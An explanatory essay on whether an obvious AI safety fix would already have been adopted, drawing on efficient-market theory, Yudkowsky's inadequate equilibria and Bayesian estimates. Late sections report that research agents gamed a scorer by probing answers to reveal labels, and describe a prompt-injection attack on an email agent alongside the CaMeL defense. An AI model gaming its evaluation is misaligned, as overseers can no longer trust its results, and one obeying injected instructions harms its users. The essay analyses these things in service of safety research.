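# Would an obvious AI safety fix already have been adopted? Efficient-market reasoning and inadequate equilibria

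## Efficient markets, exploitable opportunities and inadequate equilibria

The adoption inference is the argument that if a cheap fix for a known fault in AI systems worked, the companies that build them would already be using it. For example, if an extra round of training stopped chatbots from flattering their users, chatbot companies would already have added it. By this reasoning, an unused fix probably fails or costs more than it seems to. Researchers call known faults such as flattery and the confident statement of falsehoods failure modes.

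The reasoning comes from financial economics, which has a developed theory of it. A familiar joke illustrates the idea. One economist notices a $20 bill on the street, and another tells him it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up already. The second economist is too quick to dismiss the bill, but he is not entirely wrong. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when an individual can expect to do better than established institutions, the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) reports asking twenty young people whether they had ever found a $20 bill on the street. Five had, and only one of them had done so twice. Real bills do turn up, so it makes sense to pick one up when you see it. But a bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York is probably fake or glued down, because so many people who could see it and were free to take it have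 already walked past.

### The efficient-market hypothesis

The economist Eugene Fama gave the theory its standard statement. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient when its prices always "fully reflect" available information. He admitted that the phrase was too general to test, so he restated it in terms of expected values. Write Φ(t) for the information available at time t and p(t+1) for the price of a share one period later. The surprise in the price is

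x(t+1) = p(t+1) − E[p(t+1) | Φ(t)],

the actual price minus the price that the information gave reason to expect. In an efficient market the expected value of that surprise is zero. It follows that no trading rule based only on Φ(t) can earn, on average, more than the normal return for the risk.

An efficient price can still swing widely. Yudkowsky imagines a stock with a 30 per cent chance of rising by $10, a 20 per cent chance of falling by $15 and a 50 per cent chance of not moving. The expected gain (0.3 × $10) and the expected loss (0.2 × $15) are both $3, so even someone who knows these odds makes nothing on average by buying the stock or betting against it.

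Whether a market is efficient depends on what information Φ includes. Fama sorted the tests of the hypothesis by the information they used. Weak-form tests use past prices alone, semi-strong tests add public announcements such as annual earnings, and strong-form tests ask whether anybody holds private information that prices miss. He found no important evidence against efficiency in the weak and semi-strong tests and limited evidence against it in the strong ones. He also called the full hypothesis an extreme one that nobody should expect to be literally true. Efficiency is therefore relative to what an observer knows. The same share price may be efficient for a newspaper reader and inefficient for the company's finance director, who has seen next week's results. Yudkowsky defines an efficient market in these terms, as one whose average price changes *you* cannot predict from what you know.

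An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, attributes market efficiency to competition, fairly free entry and low information costs. A trader who spots a sign that a share will be worth more buys it, which pushes up the price until the sign no longer offers a profit. An error can persist when the person who spots it cannot act on it or gains nothing by doing so.

### Why someone has to profit from looking

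Ten years after Fama's review, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that the strict version of the hypothesis contradicts itself, because gathering information costs money. If prices already reflected everything, traders who paid for research would do no better than traders who just read the price, so they would stop paying. But if nobody did research, prices would contain none of it, and the first person to pay for some would make a large profit, so that state could not last either.

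Their model shows where the market settles instead. The return on a risky asset has two parts: θ, which a trader can learn by paying a cost c, and ε, which nobody can learn. Traders who pay will buy more when θ is high. That raises the price, so the others learn something about θ for free. They cannot learn all of it, because the supply of the asset also varies at random and a high price might mean only that supply is short. Traders go on paying for information until the informed and the uninformed are equally well off, counting the cost. At that point

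1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

The left side is the share of the variation in θ that the price does not reveal. On the right, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the quality of the information on sale (the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε). If a and n are both 1, a research cost of 0.1 leaves about 22 per cent of the variation hidden, and halving the cost reduces that to about 11 per cent. Grossman and Stiglitz call the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", and say they mean to redefine the idea of efficient markets, not to destroy it.

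Fama accepted this point in a sequel, *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (Fama, 1991). He called the extreme version of the hypothesis "surely false" and described a weaker version as more sensible economically: prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it is no longer profitable. This version allows for the occasional $20 bill, most likely where searching is expensive or the finder's reward is small. Anyone who infers that an obvious AI fix would already have been adopted is assuming that somebody had a reason to look for it.

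In the 1991 paper, Fama also discusses a problem he thought more serious than the cost of information. Nobody can test market efficiency by itself, because the test requires a model of what the correct price would have been. Odd returns could therefore reflect either an inefficient market or a wrong model. Similarly, an observer who believes a company has overlooked a cheap and useful safety fix may have misjudged what the fix would cost or what the company is trying to achieve.

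### Large gains that nobody can collect alone

Some economists applied the joke's reasoning well beyond the stock market. If rational people take every worthwhile gain, they should also negotiate sensible laws and policies, and every country should produce about as much as its resources allow. Mancur Olson thought this was plainly false. In *Big Bills Left on the Sidewalk* (1996), he tested it by looking at national borders, where institutions change abruptly but much else stays the same.

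Income per head in the richest countries was more than twenty times that in the poorest, and Olson examined which resources might explain the gap. Technology was cheap to import. Its foreign owners collected less than a fiftieth of what South Korea gained from growth between 1973 and 1979. Crowding explained little. Ireland's population fell from 5.4 million in 1821 to 3.5 million in 1986 while Great Britain's nearly quadrupled, yet Irish income per head was still about five-eighths of the British level. Skills explained part of the gap but far from all of it. New migrants to the United States from countries with a tenth or a fifth of American income earned about 55 per cent as much as native workers of the same age, sex and schooling. Olson argued that capital went where institutions made it productive, which left institutions and policies as the main explanation.

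This argument proceeds by elimination among very broad categories, and it does not show which institutions matter most. Olson has a good reply to the objection that migrants may be unusually capable people. The same person produces far more after crossing the border than before, and differences in who chooses to migrate cannot explain that increase. The divisions of Germany and Korea also suggest that institutions matter, since people with much the same culture lived under different systems and ended up with very different incomes.

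Olson argued that large gains go unclaimed in poor countries because "the really big sums cannot be picked up through uncoordinated individual actions," not because people there are slow to spot opportunities. Those sums require lasting property rights and courts that enforce contracts, which no single trader can supply. The size of a gain is therefore poor evidence that somebody has already taken it.

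### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky offers a vocabulary for cases like these and introduces it with houses. A trader who thinks a share is overpriced can short-sell it by borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later for less. The selling pulls the price down, but nobody can short-sell a particular house.

Imagine a town called Boomville with 10,000 houses for sale. Some 20,000 buyers are sure that prices can only rise, while 10,000 hedge-fund managers expect the local shale-oil business to collapse and take house prices with it. The managers can do little except decline to buy. The 20,000 optimists bid against one another until half of them drop out, and prices stay too high. But any investor can buy a house that is on sale for much less than it is worth, so underpriced houses will be rare even though many are overpriced. Foolish buyers can easily lose money in Boomville,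 and even clever ones will struggle to make any.

This market is inefficient, because an informed person can predict that prices will fall. It is also inexploitable, Yudkowsky's term for a situation in which you cannot knowingly get much more of a contested resource, such as money or prestige, than the other competitors do. People who already own a house in Boomville are an exception, because they can sell. Fees and regulations can also make a market both inefficient and inexploitable. During the 2016 American presidential election, the odds on the betting site PredictIt gave Hillary Clinton a 60 per cent chance of winning, while those on its larger international rival BetFair gave her 80 per cent. A bettor with free use of both sites could have paid 60 cents for Clinton on PredictIt and 20 cents for Trump on BetFair, and collected a dollar whoever won. American law kept Yudkowsky off BetFair,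 and on PredictIt, fees, taxes and an $850 limit on each contract cut his expected gain to around $30. Without those obstacles, other people would have closed the gap before he noticed it.

Adequacy concerns how well a system turns what it consumes into what people want from it. A system is adequate at a stated rate if its members have taken every opportunity available at that rate, and inadequate otherwise. For example, a health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if every way of saving that many lives for that amount is already in use.

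Inexploitability involves one unit, such as dollars, and concerns whether you can get more of it than your rivals. Adequacy involves the ratio between two units, such as years of healthy life per dollar. A hospital system can be very hard to beat at earning money and still produce very little health per dollar.

The adoption inference is a claim about adequacy. It assumes that AI companies turn money and engineers' time into fewer failures at a good rate, so that no easy improvements remain. These companies compete fiercely for customers and staff, but that mainly shows they are hard to beat at winning customers and staff. It supports the conclusion about safety only if a company that fixed the failure would gain more of what it competes for. This is true in some cases, but it has to be checked in each one.

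### Competition with no free energy

Yudkowsky borrows the physics term "free energy" for reward that anyone in a system can obtain once they notice it. In an efficient market, a predictable price change is free energy, and traders consume it almost at once. Boomville has no free energy even though its prices are wrong. Many institutions that do their official job badly also have none, because everyone inside them is already working as hard as they can for something other than the institution's stated purpose.

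Yudkowsky's example is American hospitals. A central line is a tube that doctors place in a large vein, and he reports that infections from these lines killed 60,000 patients a year in the United States. Hospitals that enforced a five-item checklist, which included washing one's hands before touching the line, cut the infections by half or more. For years most hospitals did not enforce it. On his account, hospitals published almost no results and patients chose the nearest one that took their insurance, so a hospital did not gain financially from having fewer infections. Hospitals still competed, but over other things. Adoption eventually spread, and infections fell by 43 per cent nationwide.

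Before that, an observer relying on the adoption inference would have concluded that hand-washing did not work. But Yudkowsky chose the case because it is striking, and one such case cannot show how often the inference is wrong.

Other systems have the same structure. Academics who compete for citations and grantmakers who compete for prestige can leave valuable research undone. Yudkowsky uses the term "Free Energy Fallacy" for the mistake of expecting that an outsider who offers to do the neglected job better will necessarily succeed. Private goals are sometimes easier to achieve because few people are competing over them. His example is the extra lighting he installed at home for his wife's winter depression.

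### Three causes of inadequacy

An inadequate equilibrium is a stable situation that most participants would like to improve but that none can improve by acting alone. Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups, and says himself that the sorting is somewhat arbitrary:

- The people who decide are not the people who benefit. The governors of the Bank of Japan controlled the country's money supply, and none of them would have received a bonus if a better policy had added a trillion dollars to the economy.
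- Information is asymmetric, meaning that one party knows something relevant that the other cannot reliably learn. The owner of a sound used car cannot convince a buyer that it is sound, because the owner of a bad one would make the same claim.
- Participants are stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium. Buyers use the classified-advertising site Craigslist because the sellers are there, and sellers use it because the buyers are, so a better site would open to an empty room.

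Economists call the gap in the Japanese example an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Yudkowsky's view that the Bank was creating too little money is disputed. Japan's economy did grow by 2.3 per cent after the Bank changed course, but that growth could have had many causes. The point about incentives holds whether or not he was right. Investors who agreed with him could not profit from that view, since share prices already reflected the policy, and only the Bank could change it.

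A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each participant is doing the best they can, given what all the others are doing. The result need not be good. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Mutual cooperation is unstable because each player is tempted to cheat, so sustaining it requires some means of enforcement. Craigslist is a more hopeful case because if everybody moved to a better site at once, nobody would want to move back. Its users may need only a way to move together.

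The three causes are so broad that a critic can use them to find fault with almost any institution. Yudkowsky warns against this, pointing out that people who mock hedge funds as stupid still cannot double their money trading large American stocks. A critic who calls an institution inadequate has to say who makes the decision, what that person stands to gain, and why nobody else can step in.

Two groups make most of the decisions about AI safety fixes. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models and choose which safety measures go into them. Nobody outside OpenAI can install a fix in ChatGPT, just as nobody outside the Bank of Japan could expand the supply of yen. The second group, academic machine learning, consists of university researchers who study how computers learn from data, invent and test new methods, and publish the results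 for anyone to read, including the labs.

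## How much it tells you that nobody has adopted a fix

Suppose a researcher thinks of a cheap remedy for a failure mode and then finds that no frontier lab uses it. That is some evidence against the remedy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much. The calculation needs three numbers:

- q is the probability that the fix works and is worth its cost, as judged before looking at who uses it.
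- a is the adoption probability, the chance that the fix would visibly be in use by now if it did work and was worth its cost.
- b is the chance that the fix would be in use by now even if it was useless.

Once the researcher has seen that nobody uses the fix, the probability that it works is

q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)].

The numerator is the chance that the fix is good and unused. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the fix is bad and unused.

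The formula is easier to follow with counts. If 300 of 1,000 proposals are good (q = 0.3), and labs adopt 95 per cent of the good ones (a = 0.95) and none of the useless ones (b = 0), then they adopt 285 proposals and leave 715 unused. Only 15 of those 715 are good, so an unused proposal has about a 2 per cent chance of being good. That chance is much higher when a is lower.

| Adoption probability (a) | Good fixes in use | Good fixes unused | All unused fixes | Chance that an unused fix works |
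|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 285 | 15 | 715 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 210 | 90 | 790 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 210 | 910 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 270 | 970 | 28% |

Non-adoption is therefore strong evidence against a fix only when a, the chance that a working fix would already have been adopted, is close to 1. When a is 0.1, non-adoption lowers the estimated chance that the fix works only from 30 per cent to 28.

Labs may also adopt useless measures, perhaps because a rival has done so or because the measure looks responsible. This weakens the inference further. If a is 0.3, increasing b from 0 to 0.2 raises the chance that an unused fix works from 23 to 27 per cent. If a and b are equal, non-adoption is no evidence of whether a fix works.

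A low a does not make a fix promising, though. Unless useless fixes are more likely to catch on than good ones, non-adoption cannot raise the estimated chance that a fix works. If q starts at 0.05 and a is only 0.1, the fix still has less than a 5 per cent chance of working.

### Estimating the adoption probability

It is hard to guess a directly. One way to estimate it is to list what would have to happen before a good fix came into use, and to put a probability on each step, given that the earlier steps had happened:

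- Someone noticed the fix (0.7).
- Someone tested it well enough to show that it works (0.5).
- Adoption pays whoever makes the decision (0.5).
- The decider can act without waiting for others (0.8).
- Enough time has passed for the fix to reach users (0.7).

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.10. A good fix therefore has only about a one in ten chance of being in use, even though no single step looks unlikely.

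These numbers are illustrative, and the method is biased because multiplying many factors makes it easy to reach a low a for anything. Ten steps at 0.8 each give about 0.11, and a critic can always add another step. Getting an a of 0.95 from five steps requires about 0.99 for each, and few people would give any step a probability that high. The steps also affect each other. A lab that expects to profit from a fix is more likely to have tested it, so someone who estimates each step as if it were independent will usually get an a that is too low.

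However, the lack of adoption is stronger evidence against a fix when there are more possible adopters. If 1,000 people walk past the $20 bill in Grand Central Station and each has just a 1 per cent chance of picking it up, the chance that somebody does is above 99.99 per cent. There are far fewer frontier labs. If the 0.10 above described one lab, and five labs decided independently, the chance that at least one adopted the fix would be 41 per cent. But labs that read the same papers and compete for the same customers will tend to pass over the same fixes, so the true figure would be between 10 and 41 per cent.

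You can check an estimate by running the same steps on measures that labs did adopt. If those measures also come out at 0.10, the estimates are probably too pessimistic.

### The winter-depression lights

Yudkowsky's attempt to treat his wife's seasonal affective disorder, or winter depression, shows how this reasoning works when the answer is unknown. The standard treatment is to sit for half an hour a day in front of a light box rated at 10,000 lux. Lux measures the light that reaches a given spot, while lumens measure how much light a lamp gives out.

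By 2014 Yudkowsky's wife had tried a small light box for an hour a day without success, but spending winter in Chile had helped. He concluded that she might need more light. He looked for published studies of much brighter home lighting and found none.

He also gave the argument for giving up at that point. By his figures, about 7 per cent of Americans had the severe form of the disorder, and light boxes worked for about half of those who tried them. That left some nine million people who might benefit from a setup costing around $1,000. A company that could prove it worked would have a large market, so somebody should already have done so.

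Yudkowsky thought a was much lower than this suggests. He did not expect any medical researcher to have formally tested Yudkowsky's first idea, and he thought that even a successful experiment might have attracted too little attention for him to find it. He based this mostly on what friends had told him about medical research, which is thin evidence. But the test cost only about $600, so he didn't need to be confident. He hung 65 LED bulbs in the living room and 65 in the bedroom. He reports that his wife's symptoms mostly went away in the winter of 2015 and partly in the following winter, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. He also wrote that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for other people.

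After he published the story online, a reader pointed out that David Chapman, who runs the website Meaningness, had already tested brighter light and written it up. Chapman's post dates from about November 2015, so a search made before then would have missed it. His lamp produced around 30,000 lumens and seemed to help him a good deal. But in *Comments on “Seriously bright light vs. winter blahs”*, Chapman (2015) acknowledged that he was a single case and could have been experiencing a placebo effect. When one of his readers suggested selling the lamps, he replied that he would want more evidence first, and that a well-controlled study of different doses would be very expensive.

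The next year he built a brighter system from lights meant for off-road driving. In Meaningness' *MORE LUX*, he says researchers had mostly stopped at 10,000 lux because that was the most they could practically get from the fluorescent bulbs of the time. If he is right, the fifth step in the chain accounts for much of the neglect. Cheap, powerful LEDs were new, and there had been little time to try them.

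Whole-room light was also less novel than Yudkowsky's search suggested. According to *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder* (2008), a light room was already the most common setting for light therapy in Sweden. That study randomly assigned fifty adults with full or milder forms of the disorder to a light room or a three-week waiting list. Patients had to travel to these rooms, which were usually in clinics, and stayed for two hours at most. Lighting a patient's home all day was new, but light rooms had been in use for years.

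*100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues, 2021) eventually tested the home version in a randomised trial of 62 patients in Germany during the winter of 2020–21. Thirty patients received strings of 40 to 70 LED bulbs, which cost around €350 and produced between 72,000 and 102,000 lumens. They spent at least six hours a day in the lit room, at least five days a week, for four weeks. The other 32 sat 20 centimetres from a standard light box for half an hour a day.

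Both groups improved considerably. The average score on a questionnaire measuring the severity of symptoms started at 27 points and fell by 11.6 with the bright rooms and 13.2 with the light boxes. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as how ill the patients were at the start. Eight people in the bright-room group and four in the light-box group had side effects, mostly headaches.

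The trial did not show that bright rooms were better than light boxes, but it was too small to detect a moderate difference. It also had no placebo group, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the light.

One result does support the idea that more light helps. The bulbs were much further from patients' eyes than the light boxes were, so despite their enormous output they delivered an average of only 1,400 to 1,800 lux at eye level. Within the bright-room group, patients who received more than the median amount improved by 16.7 points, and those who received less improved by 8.9. But this analysis was exploratory, and the amounts were not assigned at random, so patients in brighter rooms may have differed in other ways.

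The trial also left Yudkowsky's hypothesis largely untested. He had proposed brighter light for people whom light boxes had not helped, but the researchers did not select patients on that basis. Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version, *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, in *Depression and Anxiety* in 2022.

Yudkowsky's low estimate of a holds up fairly well. Several people had noticed that more light might help, but this trial was the first to compare any kind of light room with the standard light box. The researchers took the idea from his book, he helped them raise money, and their funding came from a charity and a private donor. The evidence for the treatment is weaker than the original story implies. He was right that nobody had properly tested all-day bright light at home, but the best test so far suggests it works about as well as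 the treatment doctors already recommended.

### Deference to experts

Yudkowsky uses this story to argue against what he calls modest epistemology, the view that you should not expect to do better than established experts because you could easily be deluding yourself about your abilities. Its supporters point out that if an expert's opinion seems foolish to you, yours may seem just as foolish to the expert, so your confidence doesn't settle which of you is right.

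He thinks people should instead judge each institution separately, by its incentives and its results. In his own experience, medical staff have sometimes known better than he did and sometimes not. He once feared that his girlfriend was having a stroke, but it was her first migraine, and he expects every nurse in the emergency room knew that. Another time, a dermatologist treated his dandruff as eczema, and eight years later he cleared it up himself with an antifungal shampoo. He concluded that he should check what doctors told him but also not trust his own judgment too far.

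Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues for a strong form of modesty, in which people should, on most questions, pay very little attention to the answer they personally find most convincing and adopt an idealised consensus of experts instead.

Lewis's rule does not require anyone to defer to whichever institution is in charge. When Yudkowsky criticized the Bank of Japan, he was following economists whose earlier predictions had done well, and Nobel laureates had made similar criticisms. Someone using Lewis's rule could have sided with the same economists, so the example does little to show which approach is better.

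The blogger Scott Alexander liked the book's account of how institutions fail but was disappointed by its attack on modesty (*Book Review*, Slate Star Codex, 2017). He recalled that his father used to come home from sales presentations convinced he should buy a time-share. Each time, his family reminded him that everyone who bought one regretted it, and he never bought one. Yudkowsky had written that he would take modesty more seriously if he saw modest people outperforming everyone else. Alexander replied that this is the wrong test, because the purpose of modesty is to prevent disasters. He compared Yudkowsky's approach to an investment book that recommends always buying shares because Warren Buffett got rich that way.

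Alexander accepts that deference can go too far. About half of Americans believe in creation, and it would be absurd for a biologist to conclude on that basis that evolution has a 50 per cent chance of being false. But he complains that *Inadequate Equilibria* offers only vague advice about when to defer. Yudkowsky also suggests that people urge deference partly to stop outsiders from gaining status they haven't earned. Alexander thinks they may be applying a rule that is usually right to a case where it fails.

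Another criticism, from *against shooting yourself in the foot*, concerns the prior: "we still have no idea what fraction of good-looking ideas are actually good." The essay adds that Yudkowsky offers nothing to persuade a pessimist. It credits him with reporting a failure, a meal-replacement drink he designed, as well as his success with the lights. But one success and one failure are almost no evidence of the general rate, and Yudkowsky admits he cherry-picked the lighting story.

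According to Slate Star Codex, the economist Robin Hanson called *Inadequate Equilibria* "really two separate books, tied perhaps by a mood affiliation." The calculation supports treating them separately. The account of how institutions fail helps to estimate a, the chance that someone would have adopted a good fix. The argument about modesty is mostly about whether people should discount their own enthusiasm when they set q. Alexander's father could have had an excellent theory of why other buyers overlooked time-shares and still have been wrong to buy one. Similarly, someone can be right that the labs have little reason to adopt a proposed AI fix and still be far too optimistic that it works.

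### Easy cynicism

The opposite error is to find inadequacy everywhere, which makes the method useless for telling good institutions from bad ones. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who dismisses what physicists say about the Higgs boson on the grounds that academia is broken.

The word "inadequate" also means little without a stated baseline, since every real institution fails when compared with an imaginary society of much cleverer people. Every murder could be avoided if the killer simply chose not to kill, but hardly anyone would call a whole civilisation inadequate because murders happen. Preventing them all might require constant surveillance and a vast police force. The Bank of Japan is a similar case. A government could have forced it to change policy sooner, but central banks are independent for good reasons, and removing that independence would have had its own drawbacks.

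Yudkowsky's definition of adequacy avoids this problem because it requires a stated rate, but he does not always give one for his broader claims about the incompetence of civilisation. A useful complaint about an AI lab would specify the fix, its cost and how much it would reduce the failure.

Explanations for why a fix was neglected also need checking. Some babies cannot digest food and have to be fed through a vein. On Yudkowsky's account, the formula that American hospitals used contained the wrong kinds of fat and caused fatal liver damage, although a safer product, Omegaven, existed. When selling Omegaven across state lines was illegal, some parents drove for hours every month to buy it from a hospital in Boston. Their effort is evidence against the cynical explanation that the system stayed this way because parents don't care very much about newborn babies.

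The same kind of check applies to each step in the estimate of a. Someone who thinks adopting the fix is unlikely to benefit whoever makes the decision should be able to say what the lab would lose by it, and then look for signs of that loss.

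## Checking that the fix is untried, works and is cheap

The adoption probability depends on incentives, which are hard to observe. It helps to check simpler facts first, because any one of them can answer the question. If a lab already uses the fix, or tried it and found that it did nothing, there is no neglect to explain.

### Stating the fix

"Train chatbots to stop flattering people" is too vague to check. Any lab could say that it already does so, and no experiment would count as a failure. A checkable version might be to add 5,000 examples of polite disagreement to a model's post-training, the training that shapes its behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. On a published set of questions, the model should then abandon correct answers half as often when a user objects, without becoming more stubborn about its wrong answers. The examples should cost less than $50,000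 to write.

The condition about stubbornness is there because a model could pass a test for flattery by never changing its answer. Without the condition, the fix could replace flattery with stubbornness and still look like a success.

Anyone who calls a fix cheap should also say who bears the burden of it. A filter that blocks every question about toxic chemicals may cost a lab very little to run, but it also rejects chemistry students' homework questions. The filter looks cheap if the lab counts only its computing bill, but the lab also loses revenue if those students leave for a rival.

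Vague wording also makes it harder to tell whether a fix has already been used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored AI developers on what they disclose. Earlier editions gave credit for loose descriptions of what a model could do, so the 2025 edition asked which capabilities the developer had specifically worked on in post-training. Similarly, a lab's announcement that it is "reducing flattery" doesn't show whether it uses the 5,000 examples. Searching only for the name the proposer gave the fix has the opposite problem, because it can miss a lab that has used the same method for years under another name.

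### Finding out whether a lab uses it or dropped it

The obvious place to start is a model's system card, where a lab describes the tests and safeguards for a new release. Research papers by the lab's staff often give more detail about a single method. Change logs and published system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) sometimes include small fixes that don't appear in any paper.

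Many labs also have a safety framework, which sets out how the company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. But a framework is a plan, so a measure in it may not be in use yet.

Finding nothing in any of these places is weak evidence that nobody uses the fix. In the 2025 index, the average developer scored 40.69 out of 100 for transparency, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall may come from a harder test, since 55 of the 100 questions were new and only nine were unchanged. The low level is informative all the same, and so are the answers about safety measures. Of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored:

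- eight listed the safety measures they had applied in post-training;
- five explained which risk each measure was meant to reduce;
- three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) reported how well the measures worked;
- none published the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat the evaluation.

These scores concern models that were current in the first half of 2025, and practice may have changed since. They still give a sense of how much weight to put on a lab not mentioning a fix. Suppose a lab has an even chance of using a good fix and an 8 in 13 chance of listing its measures. The chance that the fix is visibly in use is then at most 0.5 × 8/13, or 31 per cent, and probably lower, because a lab can leave measures off the list it publishes.

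Even published information is easy to miss. Six of the 13 companies did not submit reports, so the index team searched their public documents by hand and also used an AI agent to search the same kinds of source. For each company, the agent found relevant material that the team had missed on 8 to 17 of the 100 questions, and missed material that the team had found on 4 to 16. The team members were experienced researchers working through a fixed list, so someone who spends an afternoon looking for one fix will probably do worse.

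Asking the company helps. When Wan and colleagues sent out their draft scores, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 questions each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. A company may decline to answer, but sending an email takes far less time than a research project that repeats what a lab did two years ago.

A lab may still be using a measure even if its latest documents no longer mention it. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although it must still have been using electricity.

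Abandoned attempts are harder to find than current ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that researchers usually publish the methods that worked and leave out promising ideas that they tried hard to make work and couldn't. Ten teams might therefore test the same obvious fix without success and not report it, and an eleventh team would think it was untried. The best protection is to ask people who work on the failure mode in question what they have already tried. Appendices can also help, because researchers sometimes use them to report variants left out of the main results.

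### Testing it somewhere new

A study by Wen and colleagues, who work with Anthropic, shows how much a result can shrink between its first test and a commercial model. They studied weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The weak model makes mistakes, and the aim is for the strong model to learn the task without learning those mistakes. This stands in for a future problem in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

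They measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

performance gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W).

Here W is the weak teacher's score, S is the strong model's score after training on the teacher's labels, and C is the score the strong model would reach with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the method brings the strong model to 75 per cent, and correct labels would bring it to 80 per cent, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

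Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Then nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. Each could propose ideas, write code, run experiments and read what the others had found. They reached 0.97 after five days, which took 800 hours of work in total and cost about $18,000.

The difference is large, but the conditions favoured a high score. The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, and both models were small (half a billion parameters for the teacher, four billion for the student). The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods against the test. Some cheated by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment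 Researchers* (2026), the company's announcement of the study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

The researchers then tried the two best methods on subjects the agents had not worked on. The top method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double what the human-tuned methods recovered there. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but lowered coding performance. It relied on the strong model's predictions before any training, and those predictions were worse for code.

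The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, and Anthropic's own training systems. The best version improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise.

The method in that trial corrects the weak teacher's labels. It first asks the strong model, before training, which of two replies it prefers, using several wordings and both orders. It uses the answers to estimate when the teacher is likely to be wrong, then combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's preferences into a better set of labels. The strong model trains on these, and its improved judgments then help correct the labels again. On Anthropic's production data, the strong model's initial preferences were too faint to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences too crudely, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B.

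Anthropic describes the method used in this trial as the agents' "most effective", but the research write-up calls it one of the top-performing ideas and lists it at 0.78. According to the write-up, then, the 0.97 method has no reported result at production scale, so the 97 per cent figure is not proof that labs are ignoring a finished solution. The trial is not proof that the approach has failed either, because it tested only one idea and scored it in one simple way.

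A proposer should therefore test the fix on a model about as large as those in commercial use, with data from somewhere other than the original experiment. The proposer should also choose the measure of success carefully, because training with some obvious penalties leads a model to hide a behaviour instead of dropping it.

### Adding up the cost

The alignment tax is the capability, computing power, speed or revenue lost to a safety measure. Proposals often mention only one of these. Three well-known safeguards show how much these losses can differ.

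The main drawback of CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is that it makes AI agents less capable. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or database that the agent will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to find the minutes of a meeting and email them to a colleague. If the minutes contain a hidden instruction to send them to a stranger, an ordinary agent might obey it.

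CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program that finds the file, looks up the colleague's address and sends the message. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents but cannot use any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks security rules before every action. The hidden line cannot add a step to the program, and the rules can block a message to an address that came from an untrusted file.

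*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that this stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks for testing agents, with comparable performance on the tasks themselves. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) says the loss of usefulness is comparatively modest and should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The design does restrict what an agent can do, because the privileged model has to plan before the documents are read. It will struggle with a request such as "deal with whatever this email asks for".

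"Modest" is too vague for someone deciding whether to install the defence. If an agent finished 80 of 100 tasks without it and 74 with it, users would lose six tasks in every hundred, whether or not anybody was attacking them. That could be worthwhile for an agent that makes bank transfers but not for one that summarises the news. Benchmark scores also don't show whether any lab runs CaMeL in a product, so checking that takes a separate search.

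Developers can filter training data by removing documents on dangerous subjects, such as making biological weapons, before training a model on it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A model that has only learned to refuse dangerous questions may stop refusing if its new owner trains it further. The owner of a filtered model would have to teach it the missing knowledge, which should be harder.

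The developer pays for filtering once per model, whereas other safeguards add to the cost of every conversation. A rough calculation suggests that the computing bill can be small. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a word, and about six per parameter to train on it. If the filter is a model one-hundredth the size of the model being trained, and processes every document once, it adds about one three-hundredth to the computation needed for training.

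Filtering has larger drawbacks. A crude filter also removes harmless biology that researchers and students would want the model to know. A lab has to retrain an existing model to apply filtering to it. Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user pastes into the conversation or that a search tool retrieves. And it does little against failures like flattery, which is a habit rather than a set of facts that a lab could remove.

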